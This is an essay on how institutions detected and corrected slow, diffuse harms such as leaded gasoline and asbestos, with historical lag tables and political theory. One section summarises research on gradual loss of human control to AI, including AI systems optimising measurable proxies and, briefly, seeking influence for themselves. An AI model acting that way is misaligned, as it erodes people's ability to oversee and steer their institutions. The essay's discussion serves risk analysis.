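# How institutions have corrected slow, diffuse harms, and what the record suggests about AI

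## Slow, diffuse harms and the steps by which institutions correct them

A slow, diffuse harm builds up over years and is spread so thinly across many people that no single case reveals it. For decades, lead from car exhaust lowered the intelligence of children who grew up near traffic, but no doctor could examine one child and identify gasoline as the cause. Governments, courts and scientists have detected and reduced a number of such harms, usually late. How they did so is relevant to a newer worry that people may gradually lose control of their economies and governments to AI systems.

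An acute accident is much easier to respond to than a slow harm. When a chemical plant explodes, investigators know where and when it happened and can start from the wreckage. A slow harm has latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the damage it causes, which can be decades. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, reported that long latency in two of its cases had set up decades-long "pipelines" of injury before anyone could have acted to stop the exposure.

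Each dose is also small, and no one would notice the effect of one tank of fuel or one cigarette. Other causes produce many of the same injuries, so no one can tell from a heart attack or a poor test score alone what caused it. The damage is spread across many people, mostly strangers to one another, while the benefit is concentrated in a few firms that know exactly how much the product earns them.

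### Seven cases

Refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. The exhaust put lead into air, soil and household dust, and children absorbed it. Lead damages the developing brain, and in adults it raises blood pressure.

Cigarettes cause lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema in smokers, mostly after decades of use. They also harm people who breathe secondhand smoke, though less severely. Nicotine makes quitting hard, so people who start smoking in adolescence may continue for life.

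Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre that builders, shipyards and car makers used in insulation, cement sheet and brake linings. Workers who inhaled the dust, and sometimes the relatives who washed their clothes, developed scarred lungs, lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is nearly always fatal and has few other causes.

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, into refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they were stable and not poisonous. Their stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency expected this ozone loss to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over fifty years.

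Thalidomide was a sedative that drug companies sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, and pregnant women took it for nausea. By the usual estimate, it left about 10,000 babies with shortened or missing limbs and other injuries. Of the seven cases, it fits the definition of a slow, diffuse harm least well, because the damage appeared within months and nobody could overlook it. It is useful as a comparison because it shows how the same institutions respond when harm appears soon after exposure.

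Prescription opioids are painkillers related to morphine. From the mid-1990s, American doctors prescribed these drugs widely for long-lasting pain, after manufacturers assured them that addiction would be rare. Many patients and other people who got hold of the pills became dependent, and a large number died of overdoses, some after moving on to heroin or illicit fentanyl.

The main cause of climate change is carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. It builds up in the atmosphere and traps heat. The resulting heatwaves, floods and rising seas affect the whole world, including people not yet born. Nearly everybody uses these fuels, so the benefit is much less concentrated than in the other six cases.

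### The chain of correction

Correction normally takes seven steps, and different institutions carry them out.

| Step | Who normally does it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Physicians, factory inspectors, laboratory scientists | Nobody looks for the harm |
| Measurement | Health surveys, disease registries, monitoring stations | The warning remains an anecdote |
| Attribution to a cause | Epidemiologists, toxicologists, atmospheric scientists | The damage shows in the statistics, but several causes could explain it |
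| Official acceptance | Expert committees, health agencies, international panels | Lawmakers have no authoritative finding to cite |
| Binding measure | Legislatures, regulators, treaty conferences, courts | Exposure continues although the danger is public knowledge |
| Enforcement | Inspectors, customs officers, prosecutors | The rule exists and the sales go on |
| Falling harm | The bodies that made the first measurements | Nobody can tell whether the rule worked |

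An early warning is the first credible, documented statement by a competent observer that a product or practice may do harm. It often rests on a handful of cases. To measure the harm, researchers need a baseline, the level of exposure or damage that would exist without the product or practice. A baseline is hard to find when the whole population is exposed, as with air pollution. Without one, researchers cannot identify an excess, so they cannot begin to attribute it to a cause. An agency's failure to fund a baseline survey can therefore block a law twenty years later.

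Official acceptance often takes the form of a scientific assessment, a commissioned and reviewed report in which a body of experts states what is known about a policy question. How much evidence is enough depends on the burden of proof, the rule that decides whether a producer must show that a product is safe or a regulator must show that it is dangerous. When the regulator bears the burden, the more likely error is a false negative, in which a real hazard goes unregulated. A false positive, in which the law treats a harmless product as a hazard, is more likely when the producer bears it.

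Modern drug law puts the burden of proof on the producer through pre-market approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Post-market surveillance, the collection of reports and data on a product's effects after it is on sale, is then needed to find effects the trials missed. Tetraethyl lead, cigarettes, asbestos and CFCs all went on sale without such approval, so people outside the industry had to prove the harm after exposure had begun.

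The binding measure may be a statute, an agency rule, a treaty or a court judgment. Courts act mainly through mass torts, lawsuits in which many people claim damages for injuries from the same product. By this stage, producers and their customers usually face lock-in, meaning that the equipment, skills and interests built around the product make it hard to give up.

Three intervals describe the speed of the whole chain. The recognition lag is the time from the early warning until an official or authoritative scientific body accepts that the harm is real. The decision lag is the time from that acceptance to the first binding measure that substantially cuts exposure. The effect lag is the time from that measure to a measurable fall in the harm. Latency sets a minimum for the effect lag. For example, people who inhaled asbestos before a ban continue to fall ill after it.

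Real cases do not always follow this order. A court can award damages before any official body has issued a finding, and a company can withdraw a product on early case reports alone, as thalidomide's German maker did. Still, most of the seven cases went through most of the steps, and the question is where they stalled. In the preface to the European Environment Agency's case histories, the agency's executive director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, judged that missing political will "seems to be" a more important factor in them than missing information. This is his impression of a set of hazards already well known, so it does not show how often warnings fail in general. However, a theory does predict the pattern he describes.

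### Why the victims have no lobby

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if all of them are rational and would gain. Most social scientists had assumed that they would. Cleaner air, for example, reaches everyone in a city, including those who did nothing to get it. Each resident therefore does best to let others contribute, and because they all reason this way, few do. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson illustrated the effect of group size: if ten identical members share an interest, each receives a tenth of the benefit of acting for it, and if there are a million, each receives a millionth.

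Industries can organise more easily than large groups because most contain few firms. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than twenty members. He thought that business as a whole has the same trouble organising on broad national questions as other large groups, and so does not dominate politics. An industry has the advantage on matters that concern it in particular, such as whether to restrict a fuel additive or a type of insulation.

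An invented example shows how lopsided the incentives can be. A product does $4 of damage a year to each of a country's 100 million people, or $400 million in total. Ten firms make the product, and each earns $15 million a year from it, or $150 million in total. A ban would make the country $250 million a year better off, leaving aside what the product is worth to its buyers.

Suppose that a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and shifts the chance of a ban by ten percentage points in whichever direction the payer wants. A single firm with $15 million at stake would have an expected gain of $1.5 million, so it would profit from funding the campaign even if the other nine contributed nothing. The public's expected gain from a campaign of its own would be $40 million, forty times the cost, and one cent from each person would fund it. But a person who sends a cent raises the chance of a ban by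 only one in a billion, which is worth four billionths of a dollar to her. Even finding out about the problem would take her more time than $4 justifies.

Latency makes the problem worse. If the $4 of damage arrives thirty years after the sale, and people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, it counts for about 93 cents today. The total drops to $93 million, which is less than the industry's profit, so a ban that was plainly worthwhile fails the same test even though just as many people are hurt.

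Large groups do organise when they have what Olson called selective incentives, meaning rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who refuse. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer their members journals, insurance and referrals. Asbestos workers at least shared employers and sometimes a union. The future victims of a slow harm have nothing similar, and many cannot know that they belong to the group. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, notes that future victims of gun violence do not yet know who they are. The same is true of people who will get skin cancer because of a thinner ozone layer.

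The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked what kind of politics follows when a policy's costs and benefits are each either concentrated or diffuse. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book on regulatory agencies, lists his names for the four combinations.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest group politics | Client politics |
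| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

A tariff is client politics because one industry gains while millions of shoppers pay slightly more. Old-age pensions are majoritarian, since most people both pay for them and receive them. A law against a slow, diffuse harm usually belongs in the entrepreneurial category, because a few producers bear the cost and the whole population benefits. Somebody, the "entrepreneur", has to take up the cause of people who have not asked for help. Leaving the harm alone works much like a subsidy, because a few producers benefit while the damage to health is spread across the public.

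*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes what Wilson expected in the entrepreneurial cell. Legislators can gain by publicising the issue, campaigns focus on an "evil" identified with a company, and sponsors avoid compromise because it would lose the moral appeal that brought them support. Wilson also thought that organised groups can seldom create a wholly new policy unless public opinion shifts first, through dramatic events, unusual leadership, new political elites or the slow build-up of ideas in the media. Slow harms rarely produce their own focusing events, which are sudden, visible and dramatic events that move a known problem up the political agenda.

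Two of the grid's weaknesses matter for slow harms. DeLong reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Until someone has measured a harm, the public does not appear in the grid as a loser. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics itself shapes who bears the costs, so it sorts issues by whether each side is organised instead. In that version, a group can change cells by organising, roughly as asbestos victims did once they had lawyers.

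Olson's prediction also fails in places. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, points out that American environmental groups should hardly exist on this theory, yet they have lasted for decades while federal pollution rules grew stricter. Foundations paid some of their early costs, courts awarded them legal fees, and members gave small sums because they believed in the cause. Campaigners such as Ralph Nader found that they could put pressure on legislators without organising consumers, by labelling a vote as anti-consumer and letting journalists and election rivals spread the label. Melnick calls Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete", and the evidence supports him. But these groups campaigned about pollution that voters could already name, so their success is little evidence about the earlier steps of the chain, when the harm is still a doctor's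 suspicion and legislators have not yet voted on it.

### Gradual loss of control to AI

Some researchers expect AI to do damage of this slow kind. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described one version in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error makes machines good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as winning a person's vote. It does much less for goals that people cannot measure quickly, such as helping that person work out whom to vote for. As such systems take over more of the work of companies and governments, Christiano argued, they would steer society toward the measurable goals. People would get richer for a while, informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment at which everyone agreed that it was. (The second half of his post describes a more abrupt failure, in which AI systems seek influence for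 themselves.)

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people could slowly lose the ability to steer their economy, culture and government as AI systems take over work and decisions. In their view, these institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and cheaper machine substitutes would remove that need. No single AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues answer "Not necessarily" to the question of whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them.

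## How long correction took, from first warning to falling harm

The European Environment Agency followed *Late lessons from early warnings* with a second volume in 2013, and both volumes try to date these steps. The first has fourteen cases, arranged by the year of the first warning. The European Environment Agency put four questions to every author:

1. When did the first credible scientific "early warning" of potential harm appear?
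2. What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, to reduce the risk, and when?
3. What costs and benefits followed, for which groups and at what times?
4. What lessons could help people who face such decisions later?

The European Environment Agency gave authors seven questions for the second volume and added hazards that the first had left out, including leaded petrol and secondhand smoke.

The method depends on each author's judgement of what counts as credible, and most authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the ozone chapter, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The agency disclosed this and asked the authors to be as objective as possible. They knew the documents better than an outsider would, but they also had views about who was at fault.

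### Seven cases on one scale

Neither European Environment Agency volume has a chapter on thalidomide or prescription opioids, so comparing all seven cases requires combining the agency's dates with those of well-known laws, official reports and health statistics. The agency put the first clear warning at 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs. *Lessons from health hazards*, the opening part of the 2013 volume, dates the early warnings about leaded petrol to 1922–25 and the phase-down to 1977–95.

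| Case and country | Early warning | Official acceptance | First strong binding measure | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Effect lag | Dating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, United States | 1922 | 1973 | 1977 | 51 years | 4 years | 3 years | Health finding by the Environmental Protection Agency; start of phase-down; lower average blood lead by 1980 |
| Cigarettes, United States | 1950 | 1964 | 1970 | 14 years | 6 years | About 20 years | First large studies of lung cancer patients; Surgeon General's report; law against broadcast advertising; peak in men's lung cancer death rate |
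| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1930 | 1999 | 32 years | 69 years | About 24 years | Factory inspector's report; government study of workers; full ban; mesothelioma deaths clearly lower by 2023 |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1974 | 1976 | 1987 | 2 years | 11 years | About 10 years | Chemists' prediction; US National Academy of Sciences report; Montreal Protocol; falling chlorine in the stratosphere |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | November 1961 | Late 1961 | None; the maker withdrew the drug in November 1961 | Days or weeks | None | About 8 months | First warning of birth defects (doctors had reported nerve damage earlier); fewer affected births from mid-1962 |
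| Prescription opioids, United States | 2000 | 2011 | 2014 | 11 years | 3 years | About 4 years | Federal prosecutor's letter to doctors in Maine; health agency calls overdoses an epidemic; tighter rules on hydrocodone; fewer deaths from prescription opioids, though not from all opioids |
| Climate change, worldwide | 1965 | 1990 | None that has cut global emissions | 25 years | 36 years so far | Not begun | Report by the US president's science advisers; first report of the UN climate panel |

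In some cases most of the delay came before officials accepted the harm, and in others it came after. Officials took half a century to accept that leaded gasoline was harmful, then began phasing it down within a few years. British officials took 32 years to accept that asbestos dust caused disease, and another 69 passed before a ban. Among the slow harms, the damage from CFCs was recognized fastest because chemists predicted it from laboratory knowledge before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Thalidomide's harm was recognized within a few weeks because the injuries followed so soon after exposure.

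Many of these dates are open to argument. The German physician Franz Hermann Müller linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and starting from his study would lengthen the recognition lag for cigarettes from 14 to 25 years. The 1970 advertising law is also a doubtful example of a "strong" measure, since Americans could still buy as many cigarettes as they liked. The United States banned most use of CFCs in spray cans in 1977, so its own decision lag was about a year. The 1965 climate report came from a government committee, so it could count as acceptance as well as warning.

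The decision lag and the effect lag depend most on such choices, as asbestos shows. If Britain's stricter dust rules of 1969 count as the first strong measure, the decision lag drops to 39 years and the effect lag rises to 54. The total time from the first warning to a clear fall in deaths stays at about 125 years.

### Asbestos in Britain

Miners began digging white asbestos at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than a hundred products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. In *Asbestos*, their chapter in the 2001 volume, Gee and Greenberg report that two more women inspectors made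 similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Officials neither refuted the three women's observations nor acted on them.

A year after Deane's report, the London physician Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man told him that ten people had been working in his room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on industrial disease in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked the nine deaths. That year, a French inspector reported roughly fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

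Experiments on rats in 1911 strengthened the suspicion, but two further official inquiries, the last in 1917, found too little evidence to justify more action. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers considered the evidence strong enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

In 1930, a medical inspector, E. R. A. Merewether, and a factory inspector, C. W. Price, published the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 people and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter. The true share was probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness. Nobody employed for less than four years had the disease, while 66 per cent of those employed for twenty years or more did. Imperial College London's *The Asbestos Story* (2018) gives the latter figure as four-fifths.

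The government responded in 1931 with rules on dust control, medical surveillance and compensation, which Gee and Greenberg describe as the world's first for asbestos. Workers at one factory remarked that they could now see the clock on the wall, according to Imperial College London. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect the men who sprayed, sawed and fitted asbestos elsewhere, often in thicker dust. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

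Doctors reported lung cancers in asbestos workers from the 1930s, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Rochdale factory had ten times the normal risk. In South Africa, the pathologist J. C. Wagner and a local doctor traced 47 cases of mesothelioma and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. Some patients' only contact was playing on waste dumps as children. Wagner published the findings in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the disease appeared on average about forty years later.

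Defenders of the industry could answer each finding by saying that conditions had improved since the patients were exposed. The people falling ill had breathed the dust decades earlier, and nobody could yet know the effect of the current, lower levels. By the time that evidence arrived, levels would have fallen again, and defenders could give the same answer. Gee and Greenberg call this difficulty the "latency lacuna". At a conference in New York in 1964, researchers presented data on the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory to support the view that the special danger there might be gone.

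Visitors to asbestos plants also met healthy pensioners, whom workers offered as proof that the job was safe. They could not meet the workers whose deaths would have shown otherwise. Deane had warned of this in 1898, writing that every unhealthy trade has some old hands who seem to thrive.

New regulations in 1969 limited factory air to two million asbestos fibres per cubic metre, a figure set without considering cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that about one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level. The government lowered the limits and began to license contractors in 1984, after a television documentary about a dying woman. It adopted a ban on all forms of asbestos in 1998, which took effect in 1999. The EU also issued a ban in 1999, but gave member states until 2005 to apply it. France had already banned asbestos in 1997.

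Deaths kept rising for more than a decade after the ban and then levelled off for several years before they began to fall. Britain's workplace safety regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and HSE's *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives these totals:

| Period | Mesothelioma deaths in Great Britain | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
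| 1981–1994 | 11,492 | 821 |
| 1995–2004 | 16,378 | 1,638 |
| 2005–2014 | 23,176 | 2,318 |
| 2015–2024 | 24,105 | 2,411 |

The decline is recent. Weightmans' *Mesothelioma deaths continue to fall*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's data, reports an average of 2,508 deaths a year for 2011–2020 and 2,146 deaths in 2024. Deaths among men began to fall before deaths among women. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025) suggests that the heaviest exposures, in male-dominated industries such as shipbuilding, ended first, while builders kept using asbestos after 1970. UKATA, a British asbestos training association, puts deaths from all asbestos diseases, including mesothelioma, at about 5,000 a year in *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026).

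The ban itself accounts for little of this decline so far. Asbestos imports into the EU peaked in the mid-1970s, stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 and had dropped to 100,000 by 1993, six years before the EU adopted the ban. Because mesothelioma takes about forty years to develop, the cases now being avoided are mostly due to that earlier drop.

### The arithmetic of delay

If the number of people who start breathing a dangerous dust is the same every year, the cost of waiting is simple to work out:

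extra cases = people newly exposed each year × risk per person × years of delay

In a hypothetical country, 10,000 people a year start work with a dust that kills 5 per cent of them forty years later. Each year's delay in banning the dust adds 500 deaths, but the harm is hidden at first because nobody dies for forty years. By the time the first victims die, another 20,000 deaths (500 × 40) are certain, even if the dust is banned that day. Deaths would continue at 500 a year for forty years after the ban, and for most of that time a critic could say that it had achieved nothing.

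Real exposures rise and fall, risk usually increases with the length of a working life, and some cases appear earlier than the average latency and others later. Estimating the harm a delay caused therefore requires a counterfactual, a reconstruction of what would have happened if the government had acted sooner, to compare with actual events. Mégie (2006) recommended using both latency and a precautionary counterfactual to draw lessons from the ozone case.

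The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch study which estimated that a ban in 1965, once experts had accepted the mesothelioma findings, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. That is roughly 1,200 victims for each of the 28 years of delay. The earlier ban would also have saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders expected in building and compensation costs. The other 18,600 people would still have fallen ill, mostly from dust they had breathed before 1965.

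The campaign group Greenpeace Netherlands commissioned the study, and its assumption of a 1965 ban is generous. Substitutes for most uses of asbestos were available by the 1970s, and some much earlier, but a few users in 1965 might have had nothing as good. Asbestos also protected people from fire and improved car brakes, so the net saving would have been somewhat smaller than the gross figures. These benefits seem unlikely to reverse the result, given the 34,000 victims.

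### Hindsight and missing cases

Deane's warning stands out today because we know what asbestos did. Her contemporaries read it in a long annual report on the nation's factories, alongside her remarks on three other dusty trades. Murray's evidence eight years later was one sick man's account of his workmates. Deane wrote that convincing proof would take reliable statistics comparing death rates, which were practically impossible to get for any single factory in the time she had.

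The European Environment Agency asked for conclusions based on "the spirit of the times", which is hard to do in hindsight. A historian who starts from a known disaster and searches backward will nearly always find somebody who saw it coming. An official has to start from a warning, without knowing the outcome. Suppose 200 products each attract a warning as good as Deane's, and 20 of them prove disastrous. The histories of those 20 will all contain an early warning that people ignored. But an official who restricted all 200 products would have restricted 180 of them needlessly. That might still be the better policy if one disaster does more harm than nine needless restrictions, but nobody can tell from the 20 histories alone.

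Expert opinion also changed more slowly than the timeline suggests. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, argued in 1967 that outlawing asbestos in all circumstances would be "ludicrous". More than twenty years later, *Asbestos* (Murray, 1990), a chronology in a journal of industrial medicine, still held that the mineral had useful applications if industry controlled it properly.

However, officials could have taken steps short of a ban. Someone could have visited the factory to investigate the deaths of the nine workmates. Gee and Greenberg argue that long-term surveys of workers' health and dust levels were possible at the time, and when Merewether and Price finally carried out a survey, it led to regulations within a year. A survey costs little if the warning turns out to be wrong, so the case for investigating in 1906 does not depend on hindsight the way the case for a ban does.

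Another problem is that the table covers only well-known hazards, most of which governments eventually addressed. It omits harms that no one has yet recognised, which would make correction look slower, and harms that a company or inspector quietly fixed in the first year, which would make it look faster. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the lags in the table are a poor guide to how long an average hazard lasts.

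### How often the alarm was false

The first *Late lessons* volume contained only false negatives. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit false positives, or cases of needless precaution. Some recommended a book with about 25 examples, but on closer examination they would not submit even the best half dozen. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched systematically for false positives.

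Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged cases. A case counted as a regulatory false positive if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national bodies, and on journal articles only if neither had reviewed the question. They sorted the cases as follows.

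| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Acting on the risk would create another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The 28 real risks included ozone depletion, global warming, asbestos in schools and lung cancer from secondhand smoke, so critics had listed several of the best-documented harms as false alarms.

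The four that passed both tests were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return in force. In 1977 the government required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder tumours in rats by a process that most scientists think irrelevant to people. The Food and Drug Administration for years delayed approving the irradiation of food to kill germs. In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had counted 107 cases and six deaths. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and later paid another $83 million in compensation.

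Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not stop justified precaution. The first claim depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. The cases with a clear answer include 28 real risks and 4 false positives. If every unsettled case proved harmless, and regulators had acted on them all, there would be 36 false positives and 28 real risks. That assumption is extreme, but the definition makes false positives hard to find, because scientists can rarely show with confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

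A low count of false positives is also weak evidence of how many there would be under a more precautionary policy. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that existing procedures are designed to avoid false positives. Agencies would make more of these errors if they began to act on weaker evidence.

Critics of precaution also object that restrictions do harm even when the warnings are true. Restrictions can deprive people of products and create new dangers, and the best-known example is the delay of useful medicines. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary rule would forbid every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. John Graham, a specialist in risk analysis, argued that precaution after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 halted new American nuclear plants and left the country dependent on fossil fuels, which regulators then had to restrict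 as well. Hansen and Tickner reply that nuclear power's economics had already worsened. Utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the accident. This weakens Graham's example but not his general point, because restricting one technology does push people toward others.

Nitrites are preservatives that prevent botulism in cured meat but can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines, so banning them would have lowered the risk of cancer but raised the risk of botulism. In 1978, the US Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite in bacon and to add an ingredient that blocks nitrosamines from forming. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines.

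## How invisible harms were made measurable

In 1898, Lucy Deane could not get the death rates that would have proved her right about asbestos. Scientists who studied lead, tobacco, CFCs and carbon dioxide also started without the numbers they needed. In each case somebody found a way to measure the exposure or the damage. The hardest part was often establishing a baseline, because nearly everyone had already been exposed.

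### Kehoe's comparison groups

Soon after factories began making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead in 1923, workers started to hallucinate and die. General Motors asked Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist in Cincinnati, to investigate its plant in Dayton, Ohio. Kehoe compared men who handled the additive with others in the plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes how the Harvard physician David Edsall and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson attacked this reasoning at a government conference in 1925. They argued that fumes could have reached everyone in the plant, including the men who did not handle the additive.

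Kehoe eventually accepted the point and looked for people far from any industry. He chose a farming village outside Mexico City, where he again found lead in the residents and again called it natural. But he had also found lead in their dishes, and Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that the villagers cooked in and ate from this pottery, a well-known source of lead poisoning.

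A comparison between two groups can only detect the difference between them:

measured harm = harm in the exposed group − harm in the comparison group

Suppose that every 10 units of lead in the body lowers a person's score on some test by 2 points, and that someone with no lead would score 100. Factory workers carry 25 units and score 95. Their neighbours carry 20 units and score 96. A researcher who treats the neighbours as unexposed will find that lead lowered the workers' scores by one point, when it lowered them by five. He will also miss the four points that the neighbours lost. If both groups carried 25 units, he would find no harm.

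Kehoe's second mistake was to assume that a common level of lead was safe. Needleman and Gee report that he treated the presence of lead in healthy-looking workers as evidence that it did them little harm. That inference fails if the whole population is slightly ill.

After the 1925 conference, a government committee examined the risk to the wider public. It spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers, and found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded gasoline. The committee warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service never followed it up, and for the next forty years nearly all the research came from Kehoe's laboratory and others that the industry funded.

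### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident while measuring lead isotopes in rocks to find the age of the Earth. His samples kept picking up stray lead from his chemicals, the water and the air in the room. Patterson built a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, where the staff worked in gowns and masks. Other laboratories had been unknowingly adding lead to their samples, which raised every reading and made it harder to tell clean samples from contaminated ones.

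In 1965 Patterson published an estimate of how much lead people carried before they began to mine and smelt it. He proposed reserving the word "natural" for that level and calling the modern average "typical". Needleman reports Patterson's result as a hundredfold increase in the lead in human bodies, while the later chapter by Needleman and Gee gives a figure of about 600 times. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* puts 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood at about 100 times the level in pre-industrial children. That implies a baseline near 0.1 micrograms per decilitre, and the American average in 1976 was about 160 times that. The exact multiple is uncertain because pre-industrial blood cannot be tested, but by any of these figures Kehoe's "unexposed" groups were heavily exposed.

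Patterson and his colleagues also looked for places that modern lead had not reached. They sliced Greenland ice cores to track lead fallout year by year, caught tuna in deep Pacific water, and analysed mummies from before the Iron Age. Patterson was still working on the baseline a quarter of a century later. *Natural skeletal levels of lead in Homo sapiens sapiens* (Patterson, Ericson and colleagues, 1991) reports measurements of lead in the teeth and bones of Native Americans who had died 700 to 1,000 years earlier.

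The journal had asked Kehoe to review the 1965 paper. He recommended publishing it so that Patterson could "display" his faults, and called the estimate of natural lead "remarkably naive". He also argued that people had adapted to lead. Patterson replied that a few thousand years is far too short for that kind of evolution.

Both men testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war even though traffic had grown. According to Needleman, the early samples had come mostly from industrial sites and the later ones had not, so the average could fall even if the air at every site stayed the same. Patterson cited measurements from a separate national network in which lead in the same city had risen. He also reported 0.17 parts per million of lead in the blood of city dwellers and 0.11 in people outside the cities. Both groups had been exposed,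 so this comparison too understated how much human activity contributed.

Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural. He had much less evidence that it was hurting anyone, beyond the general argument that a poison that kills at high doses probably does some damage at lower ones.

### Teeth and blood

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician with training in psychiatry, supplied some of that evidence. (He later wrote or co-wrote both of the histories that describe Kehoe's errors, so he was a party to the dispute he described.) At a clinic in Philadelphia, Needleman had met a teenager who struggled with words and ideas, and he wondered how many such children had undiagnosed lead poisoning. A blood test could not tell him, because it shows only recent exposure. Bone stores lead for years, but he could not take bone from healthy children. As the public health blog The Pump Handle explains,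 milk teeth also store lead, and children shed them naturally. In a first study, 69 teeth from inner-city clinics averaged 51 parts per million of lead, while 40 teeth from the suburbs averaged 11.

Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues (1979), in *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead*, then turned to 3,329 first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, near Boston. They analysed teeth from 2,146 of them. They chose 58 children with lead levels near the top of the range and 100 with levels near the bottom, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning, and gave them a set of psychological tests. The testers did not know which group each child was in.

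The high-lead children scored about four and a half IQ points lower on average. They also did worse on tests of attention and language. Needleman and colleagues checked 39 other variables, including facts about the parents, and none explained the gap. Teachers had also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children, and the more lead a child had in their teeth, the more likely they were to get a poor rating.

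An observational study like this cannot rule out every other cause, and lead was most common in poor neighbourhoods, where children face other disadvantages. But the low-lead children had grown up with leaded gasoline too, so the measured gap could also understate the harm from lead.

A five-point difference in IQ, which the lead industry dismissed as small, is small for one child, but its effect on a population is much easier to see. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Out of a million children, about 23,000 score below 70 and another 23,000 above 130. If lead lowers every child's score by five points, the number below 70 rises to about 48,000 and the number above 130 falls to about 10,000.

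Later researchers followed children from birth or infancy instead of testing them once. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function* pooled seven such studies with 1,333 children. After adjusting for other influences, it estimated the following losses:

| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | IQ points lost |
|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 |
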